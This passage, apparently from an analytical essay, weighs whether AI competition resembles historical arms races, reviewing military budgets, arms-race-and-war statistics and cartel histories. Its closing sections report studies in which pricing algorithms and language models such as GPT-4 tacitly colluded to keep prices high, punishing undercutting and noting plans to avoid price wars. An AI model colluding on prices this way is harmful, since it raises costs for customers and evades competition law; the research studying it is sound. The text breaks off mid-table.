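American spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. SIPRI expected the fall to be short-lived, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze*. The U.S. Government requested $1.5 trillion for defence for 2027, 44 per cent more than in 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of this for "next generation technology and autonomy". Most of that money would go to drones ($53.6 billion) and government-owned AI infrastructure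 ($46 billion), according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

The $102.5 billion is about 7 per cent of the request, ten times the share that Scharre reported for 2020, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the later one includes the drones themselves. The $102.5 billion is also less than a quarter of the 44 per cent increase that the government wants, so most of the increase would go to other things.

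Congress may refuse much of the money. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that needs a separate bill, and Senator Mitch McConnell has said it is "safe to conclude" that no such bill will pass, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill*. In November a Senate committee proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, but its bill provides only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The committee proposed roughly $1.1 trillion in total, which would be about 9 per cent more than in 2026 before adjusting for inflation. Even if Congress approved everything, only the United States would pass Wallace's test, and a race needs at least two countries.

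So Scharre's conclusion still holds by Wallace's definition, but the definition has problems. On the approximate budgets given earlier, German naval spending grew by almost 12 per cent a year between 1900 and 1910, and British naval spending by about 3 per cent. By that measure Britain was not racing, even though its naval competition with Germany is the best-known arms race before the nuclear age. The comparison is a little unfair to Wallace, who counted all military spending, and a ten-year average hides the rush after 1909. Still, Britain started with a large navy and could respond to Germany by moving ships and replacing old ones without a huge increase in its budget.

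If investors finance the full $9 trillion that Ferguson mentions, companies will spend an average of $1.8 trillion a year over five years, nearly twice what the United States spent on its military in 2025. Scharre argues that counting private money would weaken the case for calling this an arms race, since most of it does not pay for weapons. That was a good argument in 2021, but it is less convincing now that a company can develop a model as useful for hacking as Mythos without the cost appearing in any military budget. "Technology race" still describes most of this spending better than "arms race" does, but a test based on military budgets could miss a change in military strength.

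Scharre thinks that calling the competition an arms race could encourage armed forces to cut testing short. He prefers to call it a security dilemma, but he still sees a danger. If one army lets machines make faster decisions, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, until commanders can no longer control the fighting. McNamara agrees that leaders who talk of a race intensify the competition, but thinks the comparison is also a useful warning. Neither offers much evidence of how such talk affects policy.

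### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Some sceptics think we should study a different part of history. According to a book review from the IMF (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks power shifts towards the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, whoever invented it. He disagrees with the theory, popularised by historians such as Paul Kennedy, that a country rises by being first to adopt a disruptive technology and dominating the new industries.

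Ding's example is the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in advanced chemicals, which many scholars regard as the reason it could challenge Britain. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding told Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that the Americans gained most from interchangeable manufacturing, making parts uniform enough to fit any machine of the same type. They used it for sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Other countries had better research centres, but the United States had more ordinary mechanical engineers, partly because it had set up practical engineering courses at public universities across the country.

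This kind of change is slow because other things have to change with it. Factories originally drove all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, owners had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building. Ding says major technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society.

If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a year or so matters little to a country's long-run power, so a government has less reason than in a winner-takes-all race to accept unsafe systems in order to come first. Ding's argument is less reassuring for a company, which can go bankrupt while its country prospers.

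Ding is mainly concerned with economic power over decades. The atomic bomb affected world politics in 1945, long before nuclear power stations supplied electricity. An AI system that could disable a rival's defences might also do so without spreading through the economy. AI could also spread faster than electricity did. Schneider pointed out that the United States already has a national market and investors looking for new technology to finance, though he worried that very fast change could provoke laws against it.

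Slow change can have enormous effects. Scharre notes that Europe, China and India each had between a quarter and a third of the world's manufacturing in 1790. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 and India less than 2, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. A country that was slow to adopt industrial machinery had decades to catch up but could still end up under foreign rule.

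Ding also reasons from a few cases. One is Japan, which dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but used computers less widely than the United States and then stopped catching up. Ding acknowledges that Japan's fiscal and monetary policies were part of the reason. His argument therefore supports using a different reference class but does not show that history is a poor guide.

### What the nuclear comparison can do

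Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ greatly but thinks comparing them is still worthwhile. She searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then looked for more in their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, and left out those that only mentioned the nuclear comparison.

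She sorted the 43 works that remained into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These works study how scientists and governments first tried to control nuclear technology, including Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret.
- **International security.** These adapt ideas such as deterrence to competition between the United States and China.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and most of those stress how hard it would be to copy.
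- **Domestic safety regulation.** These borrow from the rules for nuclear power, such as making an operator show that risks are below a set level before it may go ahead.

Hatz concludes that even a loose comparison can be useful, because it can supply concepts, provide warnings about policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

The last of these still applies despite almost any difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Because American officials seriously proposed the Baruch Plan, it is hard to dismiss international ownership of AI chips as unthinkable. But the plan failed, so the precedent shows only that governments might discuss the idea.

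Concepts carry over to AI less easily. One work in the review proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power avoids seeking dominance because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each superpower could retaliate after an attack. Sabotage, however, has to happen before the rival finishes its project, so it depends on finding the project in time. The nuclear comparison helps identify this condition, but the long nuclear peace is not evidence that AI rivals would find each other's projects in time.

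A precedent used as a warning must also resemble AI, but only in the respect that caused the failure. The usual lesson drawn from the Baruch Plan is that a country will reject an agreement that keeps it behind. This could apply to software as well as to uranium, if the lagging country thinks it can catch up. Another study in the review notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, and concludes that developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time. That lesson may apply even more strongly to AI if companies guard their secrets less well than a wartime army did.

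Hatz defends three uses of the analogy, and none of them is prediction. People who say that an AI race will probably end in disaster, or that a slowdown pact could last, are using past cases as evidence of what is likely. They need cases that resemble AI in whatever produced the outcome, and her defence does not help them much.

### How writers choose their cases

Even a precedent that closely resembles AI can mislead if it was chosen for its outcome. A writer who wants to warn about AI might cite the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, while one who wants a treaty might cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Both are easy to choose because readers know them and historians have written about them at length.

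Studying only the technology races that ended in disaster cannot show whether cutting testing short made disaster more likely. Suppose there were 100 races, ten ended in disaster, and the competitors had cut testing short in eight of those ten. If they had also cut testing short in 72 of the 90 races that ended well, the chance of disaster was 10 per cent with or without proper testing. If they had done so in only 18 of the 90, the chance was about 31 per cent with shortened testing and under 3 per cent with proper testing.

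Scharre's evidence on rushed testing does not show how often armed forces skip tests without an accident. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the Pentagon carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The link is convincing in this case because investigators traced it.

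Successes are just as easy to misread. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and admirers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty give much of the credit to the stigma it attached to acquiring them. McNamara points out that the weapons are also hard to build. If that difficulty is the main reason so few countries have them, a similar treaty would do much less to limit the spread of AI systems that others can easily copy.

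The works that Hatz reviews variously attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to the growing Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve American dominance. Each explanation suggests a different lesson for AI, and one failure is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

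## Do arms races end in war?

Huntington (1987), in an essay first published in 1958, asked when arms races are a prelude to war and when they are a substitute for it. Political scientists have since collected every serious dispute between certain states over a long period, to avoid choosing cases by their outcome. They check whether the disputes that followed an arms race became wars more often than the others.

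An arms race could plausibly either prevent a war or help cause one. If both rivals arm, they may reach a point where neither could win without unacceptable losses, which gives both a reason to keep the peace. But each round of arming can deepen mistrust, strengthen hardliners, and leave leaders with fewer ways to back down.

### Counting disputes

In this research, a "dispute" consists of one or more events in which a state threatens, displays or uses military force against another (Gibler and Miller, 2023, *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014*). It can be as minor as a warship sailing close to a rival's coast. A "war" usually means a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

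Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, compared 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending, to limit the effect of any one unusual year, and used it to estimate how fast spending was growing before the dispute. He then multiplied the two countries' growth rates and counted a high product as an arms race. He concluded that arms races were at least an early warning that a dispute might become a war, and might well help to cause the war.

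Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 and found a much weaker link. He counted an arms race when both countries had increased their military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year in the three years before the dispute. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several combinations of arms race measures and lists of disputes. In the test shown below, she applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of major-power disputes.

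In 2025 Miller repeated the comparison with newer data, which he called *mmb_war*. He looked at confrontations between strategic rivals, which are states that regard each other as threatening competitors, whether or not they are major powers. He counted an arms race if both states had begun a military build-up before the confrontation and were still building up. The underlying records run from 1816 to 2014 and follow the standard rules for identifying disputes, according to the University of Alabama's *Data User Agreement*.

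| | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |
| Miller's *mmb_war* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 |

The risk ratio is the share of disputes preceded by an arms race that became wars, divided by the share of other disputes that did. For Wallace this is 23/28 divided by 3/71, or about 19. No later count in the table gives a ratio close to that.

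Other researchers could not reproduce Wallace's index because he never made the full measure public. The index also multiplies the two countries' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up can count as a race. Two countries whose military spending each grew by 8 per cent a year would score 64. If one country's spending grew by 30 per cent and the other's by an ordinary 3 per cent, they would score 90, although only one of them was arming quickly.

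The world wars also supplied most of Wallace's evidence, because he counted each pair of opponents separately. A war between three allies and two enemies appears in his data as six wars, even if they all grew out of one crisis. He included pairs that began fighting each other when a wider war was already under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. Sample removed the disputed world-war pairs from her own tests and still found a link between arms races and war.

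Diehl and Sample found that similar shares of disputes became wars after an arms race, 23 per cent in Diehl's data and 26 per cent in Sample's. But Diehl had only 13 such disputes. If arms races made no difference, about 1.8 of them would be expected to become wars. Three did, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time. Of Sample's 53 disputes, 6.4 would be expected to become wars and 14 did, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000. Diehl showed that Wallace's result was far too strong, but he had too few cases to rule out that the risk of war is three times as high after an arms race.

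Sample found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years of the dispute. This is a fair criticism of a count that stops when the dispute ends. However, a longer period also gives countries without an arms race more time to go to war, so the finding strengthens the case for a link between arms races and war only if wars between those countries were rarer over the same five years.

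Miller's count has by far the most cases, but they are not independent. He also counted wars by pairs of countries, so one large war can still appear many times. If the cases were independent, the difference he found would be very unlikely to be due to chance. His measure of build-ups is also provisional. Still, he and Sample found similar ratios using different lists of disputes. Taken together, their results make a risk two or three times as high a better estimate than Wallace's 19 times.

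### Does the race cause the war?

Even a reliable ratio would not show that arms races cause wars. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) asked researchers to find out whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be direct if, for example, a government attacked because it feared that its rival's build-up would soon make victory impossible. It would be indirect if arming strengthened hardliners, who then handled the next dispute badly. It would be spurious if a quarrel over territory led to both the arms race and the war, in which case the war might have happened without the race.

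Eritrea and Ethiopia went to war over their border in 1998, after a mutual build-up that had arguably begun in 1996. The build-up could have made the war more likely, but the dates are also consistent with both governments preparing for a war they already expected.

A shared cause could produce ratios as high as those in the table. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, of which 200 are bitter and 800 are mild. A bitter dispute has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a war and a mild one has a 2.5 per cent chance, with or without an arms race. Arms races precede half of the bitter disputes but only 5 per cent of the mild ones.

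| | Wars in bitter disputes | Wars in mild disputes | All wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an arms race | 20 of 100 | 1 of 40 | 21 of 140 (15%) |
| Without one | 20 of 100 | 19 of 760 | 39 of 860 (4.5%) |

The risk ratio is 3.3, slightly above Sample's, although arms races have no effect at all in this example.

Some evidence suggests that real arms races follow this pattern. Rider found in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) that arms races are most likely when rivals are competing over something very important to them. Such stakes would also make them more willing to fight. In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl examined whether rivalry accounts for both arms races and wars. They argued that researchers have to study an arms race as part of the rivalry behind it, since rivals are more likely than other states both to arm against each other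 and to fight.

One remedy is to compare rivals only with other rivals. Miller did this, so his ratio of 2.6 cannot come from comparing enemies with friends. But some rivalries are much more hostile than others, and the more hostile rivals may be the ones that arm.

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed another problem with earlier counts, which all started with disputes, when deterrence had already failed. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals do not arm and have 40 disputes and four wars, while another 100 pairs arm against each other and have 16 disputes and four wars. War is equally common in both groups, but the share of disputes that become wars is 10 per cent in the first and 25 per cent in the second, or 2.5 times as high. A count per dispute would also miss the 24 disputes that arming prevented in this example.

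Gibler and his co-authors therefore identified arms races first, without regard to whether a dispute followed. The dataset *grh_arms_races*, in the conflict-research software package peacesciencer, lists the 71 races they found. They then followed strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, so arming did not deter disputes in this sample.

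They also used a statistical model to allow for a shared cause. The model treats whether a pair of rivals gets into a dispute separately from whether that dispute becomes a war, so that hostility which leads to disputes does not automatically make arms races look like a cause of war. Arms races were still associated with both disputes and their escalation to war. This is the best evidence in the debate that arms races themselves do some harm, but it depends on how well the model accounts for hostility that nobody can measure directly.

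Nioutsikos, who has studied Greece and Turkey, thinks this kind of research has reached a stalemate because motives are hard to establish. Two countries may expand their armies at the same time in response to each other, or because each is worried about some other country. Only the first is an arms race, but both look the same in military budgets. Crescenzi and Diehl had recommended relying less on spending data and testing several possible causes together, and Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, largely agreed.

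### Military spending and conflict since 1948

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, asked whether a country that spends more on its military becomes more or less likely to be in a conflict. The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 161 countries over 75 years and includes civil wars. It counts fighting as a conflict if it killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. By this definition, countries were in conflict about 26 per cent of the time.

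Benmelech and Monteiro compared each country with itself over time, so a permanent feature such as a hostile neighbour could not explain the result. They also accounted for worldwide trends and for whether the country had been in conflict the year before, which was by far the best predictor of conflict. They repeated the calculation for conflict in each year from one to 20 years ahead.

They found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its spending. In the long run, the chance of conflict was about 0.6 percentage points lower after a 12 per cent increase, the size of an average yearly change. That would take it from 26 per cent to 25.4. A country that increased spending by 12 per cent every year for ten years would triple its budget, but by their estimate its risk would fall only to about 24 per cent.

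When the participants in a conflict had spent 12 per cent more in total, annual battle deaths were 1.8 per cent higher. A country that had itself spent 12 per cent more lost 3.4 per cent fewer people, so the extra deaths were among its opponents. Traditional deterrence theory would predict that deadlier wars are much less likely, but the effect on the likelihood of war was small. Benmelech and Monteiro think this is because conflicts tend to continue once they have started.

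The long-run fall was entirely in conflicts between governments and other groups, such as rebels. Higher spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states. This fall occurred in democracies, while autocracies saw little change. Evidence that a democracy can deter rebels by spending more on its army has little bearing on the rivalry between the United States and China.

Benmelech and Monteiro therefore also examined pairs of countries, adding the two military budgets together. They found that joint spending had no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between the two. When they included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in joint spending lowered the chance of conflict ten years later by about 5.4 per cent. This is a larger proportional fall than the 2.4 per cent in the country-level data, but a smaller absolute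 one, about 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.6, because the average chance of conflict in a given year was only 2 per cent for these pairs.

The paired result also rests on at most 61 conflicts, and it covers only pairs of countries that had been in conflict at least once between 1948 and 2023. Benmelech and Monteiro left out the rest because most pairs, such as Nigeria and Chile, had no reason to fight. This also excluded any two countries that had a serious quarrel but always deterred each other. With every pair included, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

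They argue that the true effect of spending is probably at least as peaceful as their estimates suggest, because governments arm when they expect a war, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is. This argument is convincing for the first few years, but less so for the long run. If a government spends most during a dangerous period, and the danger later passes for other reasons, the country will look safer ten years afterwards even if the spending did nothing.

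These findings contradict Gibler and his co-authors less than they seem to. A country's military budget can grow without a rival responding, and two countries' joint budget can grow when only one of them is arming, so neither measure identifies arms races as Gibler's list does. The studies also cover different periods. When Benmelech and Monteiro ended their data before the late 1990s, they found a positive short-run relationship between spending and conflict, which had been weakening since the 1970s. Spending may therefore have been more dangerous during the Cold War than it has been since.

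### From disputes to a race in AI

Miller's figure of 21 per cent is the share of confrontations that became wars when a build-up had already begun. The chance that an arms race ends in war also depends on how many confrontations the race produces. If each confrontation had an independent 21 per cent chance of becoming a war, a race with three confrontations would have a 51 per cent chance of ending in war. The United States and the Soviet Union had many confrontations during the Cold War but never fought a war against each other.

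Whether an arms race counts as ending in war also depends on how recent the build-up has to be. The naval race between Britain and Germany, for example, had slowed by the time they went to war in 1914.

Even after an arms race, most disputes end without war. *Armaments without War* (Diehl 1985) found that among disputes that ended this way, those that followed an arms race were more likely to end with one side giving in and less likely to end in stalemate. Build-ups by only one side had no such effect. An AI race could likewise end with one country giving in to the other over an issue such as Taiwan, which would look peaceful in a study that only counts wars.

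A race in AI might not appear in these data as an arms race. Average growth in the Chinese and American military budgets since 2016 has been below Diehl's threshold of 8 per cent a year, so a dispute between the two countries today would probably be classified as occurring without an arms race.

A newer dataset, from *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), records when each country adopted each of 29 military technologies between 1816 and 2023, from small arms to armed drones. Researchers could use it to test whether rivals that adopt new weapons quickly are more likely to fight, even when their budgets barely change. This would be a closer comparison with AI than troop numbers or military spending, though it would still leave out software for attacking a rival's computers.

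The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, unlike most of the pairs of countries in data going back to 1816, and this may make them more careful in a crisis. None of these studies covers accidents with poorly tested AI systems.

A government in a crisis may not need to know whether arms races cause wars or only accompany the hostility that causes them. Wallace's idea of an early warning works either way, because a dispute between rivals deserves more caution when they are arming quickly. The distinction matters much more for a slowdown pact. If the race itself makes war more likely, slowing AI development could reduce that risk. If the quarrel over Taiwan is causing both the race and the danger of war, a pact might still prevent accidents but would leave the quarrel unresolved.

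## How long does collusion last, and does AI make it easier?

Cartels provide the most evidence on how long rivals can keep an agreement that no higher authority enforces. Economists have records of well over a thousand cartels, far more cases than exist in arms control.

### How long cartels lasted

In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price-cutting would bring most cartels down. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, tested this idea against dozens of earlier studies. They found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though the figure varied with the sample.

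| Sample | Legal when formed? | Average duration, years |
|---|---|---|
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | Mostly | 3.7 |
| International cartels prosecuted in the 1990s | No | About 5 |
| American export cartels, 1918–1965 | Yes | 5.3 |
| Cartels prosecuted in the United States, 1955–1997 | No | 5.4 |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Yes | 10 |

The averages include many cartels that collapsed within a year and others that lasted for decades. Producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, began trying to fix prices in January 1990 and gave up by November because one of the biggest producers refused to cooperate. Makers of sorbates, which preserve food, kept their cartel going from 1979 to 1997. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before it first broke down.

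Cheating ended fewer cartels than one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma. In four samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement together accounted for 24 to 59 per cent of breakdowns. Levenstein and Suslow also compared detailed histories of 19 industries with 50 cartels. Cheating ended fewer than one in ten of these cartels. New competitors ended just over a third, and wars and legal action ended about a quarter. Causes are probably easier to identify from the detailed histories, but scholars tend to choose industries with long or eventful pasts.

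Successful cartels worked hard to prevent cheating, so these figures do not show that it was harmless. In the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995, senior executives called "the masters" set the broad terms, and their subordinates, "the sherpas", ran the cartel day to day. Members exchanged sales figures every month. A company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy citric acid from one that had sold less. This removed most of the gain from overselling, without the need for a price war.

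*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) examined recent international cartels more closely. Cartels became significantly more likely to end, from any cause, after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement. Cartels that had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the threat of retaliation holds cartels together. But retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel already in trouble, since members who trust one another seldom need it.

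The evidence better supports another of the theory's predictions, that high real interest rates make cheating more tempting because they make future profits worth less today. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013 and found that they were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

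### Cartels that nobody caught

Researchers know about illegal cartels mainly from prosecutions, so selection bias could make cartels look either more or less durable than they are. The direction of the bias depends on how cartels differ from one another.

Suppose first that cartels differ only in how quickly they collapse on their own. Investigators find any cartel at a rate of 0.1 a year. Fragile cartels also collapse on their own at a rate of 0.9 a year, and sturdy ones at a rate of 0.1. With both risks combined, fragile cartels last one year on average and sturdy ones last five. Out of a hundred cartels of each type, investigators would catch 10 fragile ones and 50 sturdy ones.

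Now suppose that a hundred careless cartels and a hundred careful ones differ only in secrecy. All of them fall apart on their own at a rate of 0.1 a year, but investigators find the careless ones at a rate of 0.4 a year and the careful ones at 0.025. The careless cartels last two years on average and the careful ones eight. Investigators would catch 80 of the careless cartels and 20 of the careful ones.

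| | Average life of caught cartels, years | Average life of all cartels, years |
|---|---|---|
| Cartels differ in sturdiness | 4.3 | 3 |
| Cartels differ in secrecy | 3.2 | 5 |

Court records therefore overstate duration in the first case and understate it in the second. If every cartel faced the same two rates, the average duration in the records would be correct.

Legal cartels offer a partial check on the bias from studying prosecuted ones, because their members often signed openly and left public records. Courts generally would not enforce the international agreements, so those members still had to deal with cheating themselves. Some averages for legal cartels are higher than those for prosecuted cartels and some are lower, which suggests that the bias is not enormous. However, the Japanese export cartels are a poor guide to what companies can manage alone, since their government actively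 supported them.

### How much cartels raised prices

A cartel agreement can last for years with little effect on prices. John Connor, an American economist, therefore collected published estimates of the overcharge, which is how much a cartel raised prices above what they would otherwise have been. In his 2010 survey, the average overcharge was about 50 per cent for cartels that raised prices at all. A few very large estimates pulled up that average, and the median was only about 23 per cent.

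Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni objected that Connor's figures were estimates by many people using different methods, not observed overcharges. Some methods tend to overestimate, and striking results may be more likely to be published. After correcting for such errors, they put both the average and the median overcharge at about 16 per cent. On a product that would have cost $100, the dispute is over whether a typical cartel added $16 or $23, and whether the average was as high as $50. Even $16 is a substantial reward for keeping an agreement. But all these figures come mostly from discovered cartels, and large price rises may have exposed some of them.

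### The railway cartel of the 1880s

In 1879 the railways that carried freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. This was legal, since Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, until 1890. The members agreed on rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Every week the committee's office circulated the members' figures, so each could see how much the others had carried.

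The weekly figures did not include prices, so a railway could secretly offer a grain merchant a discount, and its rivals would notice only that their own shares had fallen. Shares also changed when no railway had cheated. Most of the freight was grain, so traffic depended on the harvest, and ships on the Great Lakes took much of the grain whenever the lakes were free of ice.

In a 1983 article, the economist Robert Porter studied the cartel's weekly records from 1880 to 1886. He looked for abrupt changes in pricing that demand, lake shipping and the arrival of new railways could not explain, and concluded that the members had alternated between cooperation and price wars. The main wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885.

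| | Cooperation | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for grain, cents per 100 pounds | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| Grain carried, tons a week | 25,900 | 38,700 |
| Revenue, dollars a week | 144,000 | 129,000 |

Cooperation raised the railways' revenue by about 11 per cent even though they carried a third less grain, so their profits must have risen by more than 11 per cent.

After each price war the railways went back to high rates. Porter and Edward Green had a theory that explains why, in which the wars sustained the cartel by deterring cheating. If members ignored any fall in their shares that might be bad luck, cheats could always blame the market. So members have to start a price war whenever the figures look suspicious enough, even if nobody has cheated, and end it after a while.

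Levenstein and Suslow count the same cartel as three separate cartels that lasted 1.7 years on average. The railways are therefore an example of lasting cooperation if we treat a price war as a punishment, but of repeated failure if we treat it as a collapse. The return to high rates supports Porter's reading, but new railways entered the market in these years, and some of the price wars may have been over how large a share they should get.

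### How many companies can collude

The railways were few in number, which made their task easier. Suppose that *n* equal companies sell the same good and share a monopoly profit of Π in every round. If one of them undercuts the others by a penny, it wins all the customers and takes almost the whole of Π. From the next round on, the others cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit. Colluding for ever is worth Π/*n* in each round, so it pays when

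Π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For collusion to last, the discount factor, δ, has to be at least 0.5 with two companies, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. The minimum rises because each company in a larger cartel has a smaller share to lose by cheating but can still capture the whole market for a round.

Speed matters because δ applies to one round, and a round lasts only until rivals can respond. If five companies each value next year's profit at 75 per cent of this year's and learn one another's prices once a year, δ is 0.75 and collusion fails. If they learn them every month, the monthly δ is about 0.976, which in principle is high enough to sustain collusion among as many as 42 companies.

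The main theoretical reason to expect software to help companies collude is that it can check rivals' prices every few minutes and respond at once. But the formula leaves out that the companies also have to agree on a price and keep newcomers out. In the detailed histories, newcomers were a bigger problem than cheating, and faster software doesn't stop them.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

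Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple programs could reach high prices without anyone telling them to collude. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one works in each situation. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market, and each one's only information was the previous round's prices and its own profit.

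The programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would have made over competing companies. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and his co-authors forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both prices rose again over the next few rounds. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, much as in the railway cartel. The effect weakened with more sellers. In the standard version of the market, two programs gained 85 per cent of the possible extra profit, three gained 64 per cent and four gained 56 per cent.

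Critics doubted that this would happen in a real market. The programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would be more than 2,000 years at one price change a day. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals unlike the ones it had trained against. Competitors could also learn to exploit it.

Other economists questioned whether the programs had learned to collude. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices depended heavily on how a program learned. If it calculated what it would have earned at prices it had not tried, prices could fall close to the competitive level. Some of the high prices may therefore have come from programs that never discovered they could earn more by undercutting their competitors. Customers pay the same whether or not the programs are colluding, but high prices of this kind would be unlikely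 to last once a company installed better software.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their price changes to the authorities and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought the software, so they identified likely users by sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster responses to nearby rivals.

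In the 2020 version of the study, stations with local competitors raised their margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) by about 9 per cent after adopting the software. Stations without local competitors did not raise theirs, which counts against the idea that the software simply set prices better. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28 per cent if both did. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted it.

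A 28 per cent rise in the margin is a much smaller percentage rise in the price of petrol, because the margin is a small part of what drivers pay. The study also does not show what the programs were doing. They may have gradually learned to collude, as the delay suggests, or matched every price cut so quickly that undercutting no longer won customers, which would need no learning. Stations could also have bought the software when local conditions were changing for other reasons. The researchers tried to allow for this by using each brand's decisions across the country to predict whether its individual stations would buy the software.

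### Language models that set prices

A language model avoids the main practical objections to Q-learning because it needs no long training in a particular market and can handle a wide range of situations. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market that Calvano and his co-authors used. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

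Each run lasted 300 rounds. In each round, a copy received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, along with the notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It was given the cost of making the product but not how demand worked. It could communicate with the other copy only through prices, and nobody told it that its competitor was a computer. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

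Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version added a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more of the product. With this reminder, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about 15 per cent above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the other version, which instead repeated that profit was important. Profits were then close to a monopolist's, and prices sometimes rose above the monopoly level.

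The models may have set high prices to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's notes may not reflect what determines its prices, so the researchers tested the link directly. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set prices again. The new prices were substantially higher than the original ones.

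In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They used the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was still 22 per cent above the competitive level, at 1.79. Profits rose less, because results for the sellers varied between runs. On average, the sellers made a little under half of the extra profit a monopolist would have made.

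One result does not fit the repeated game well, because impatient companies should have less reason to collude. When GPT-4 was told that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, its prices again averaged 1.69, and it mentioned price wars in its notes more often than before. However, the instruction did not specify how strongly to prefer early profit, and with two sellers even a fairly impatient company may do better by colluding.

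### Sellers that differ

Real competitors are unlikely to have the same model, data and aims. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter. They used a freely available 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same kind of market. They ran each combination ten times, ending a run when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

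| Sellers | Average price | Rise above competitive price, per cent |
|---|---|---|
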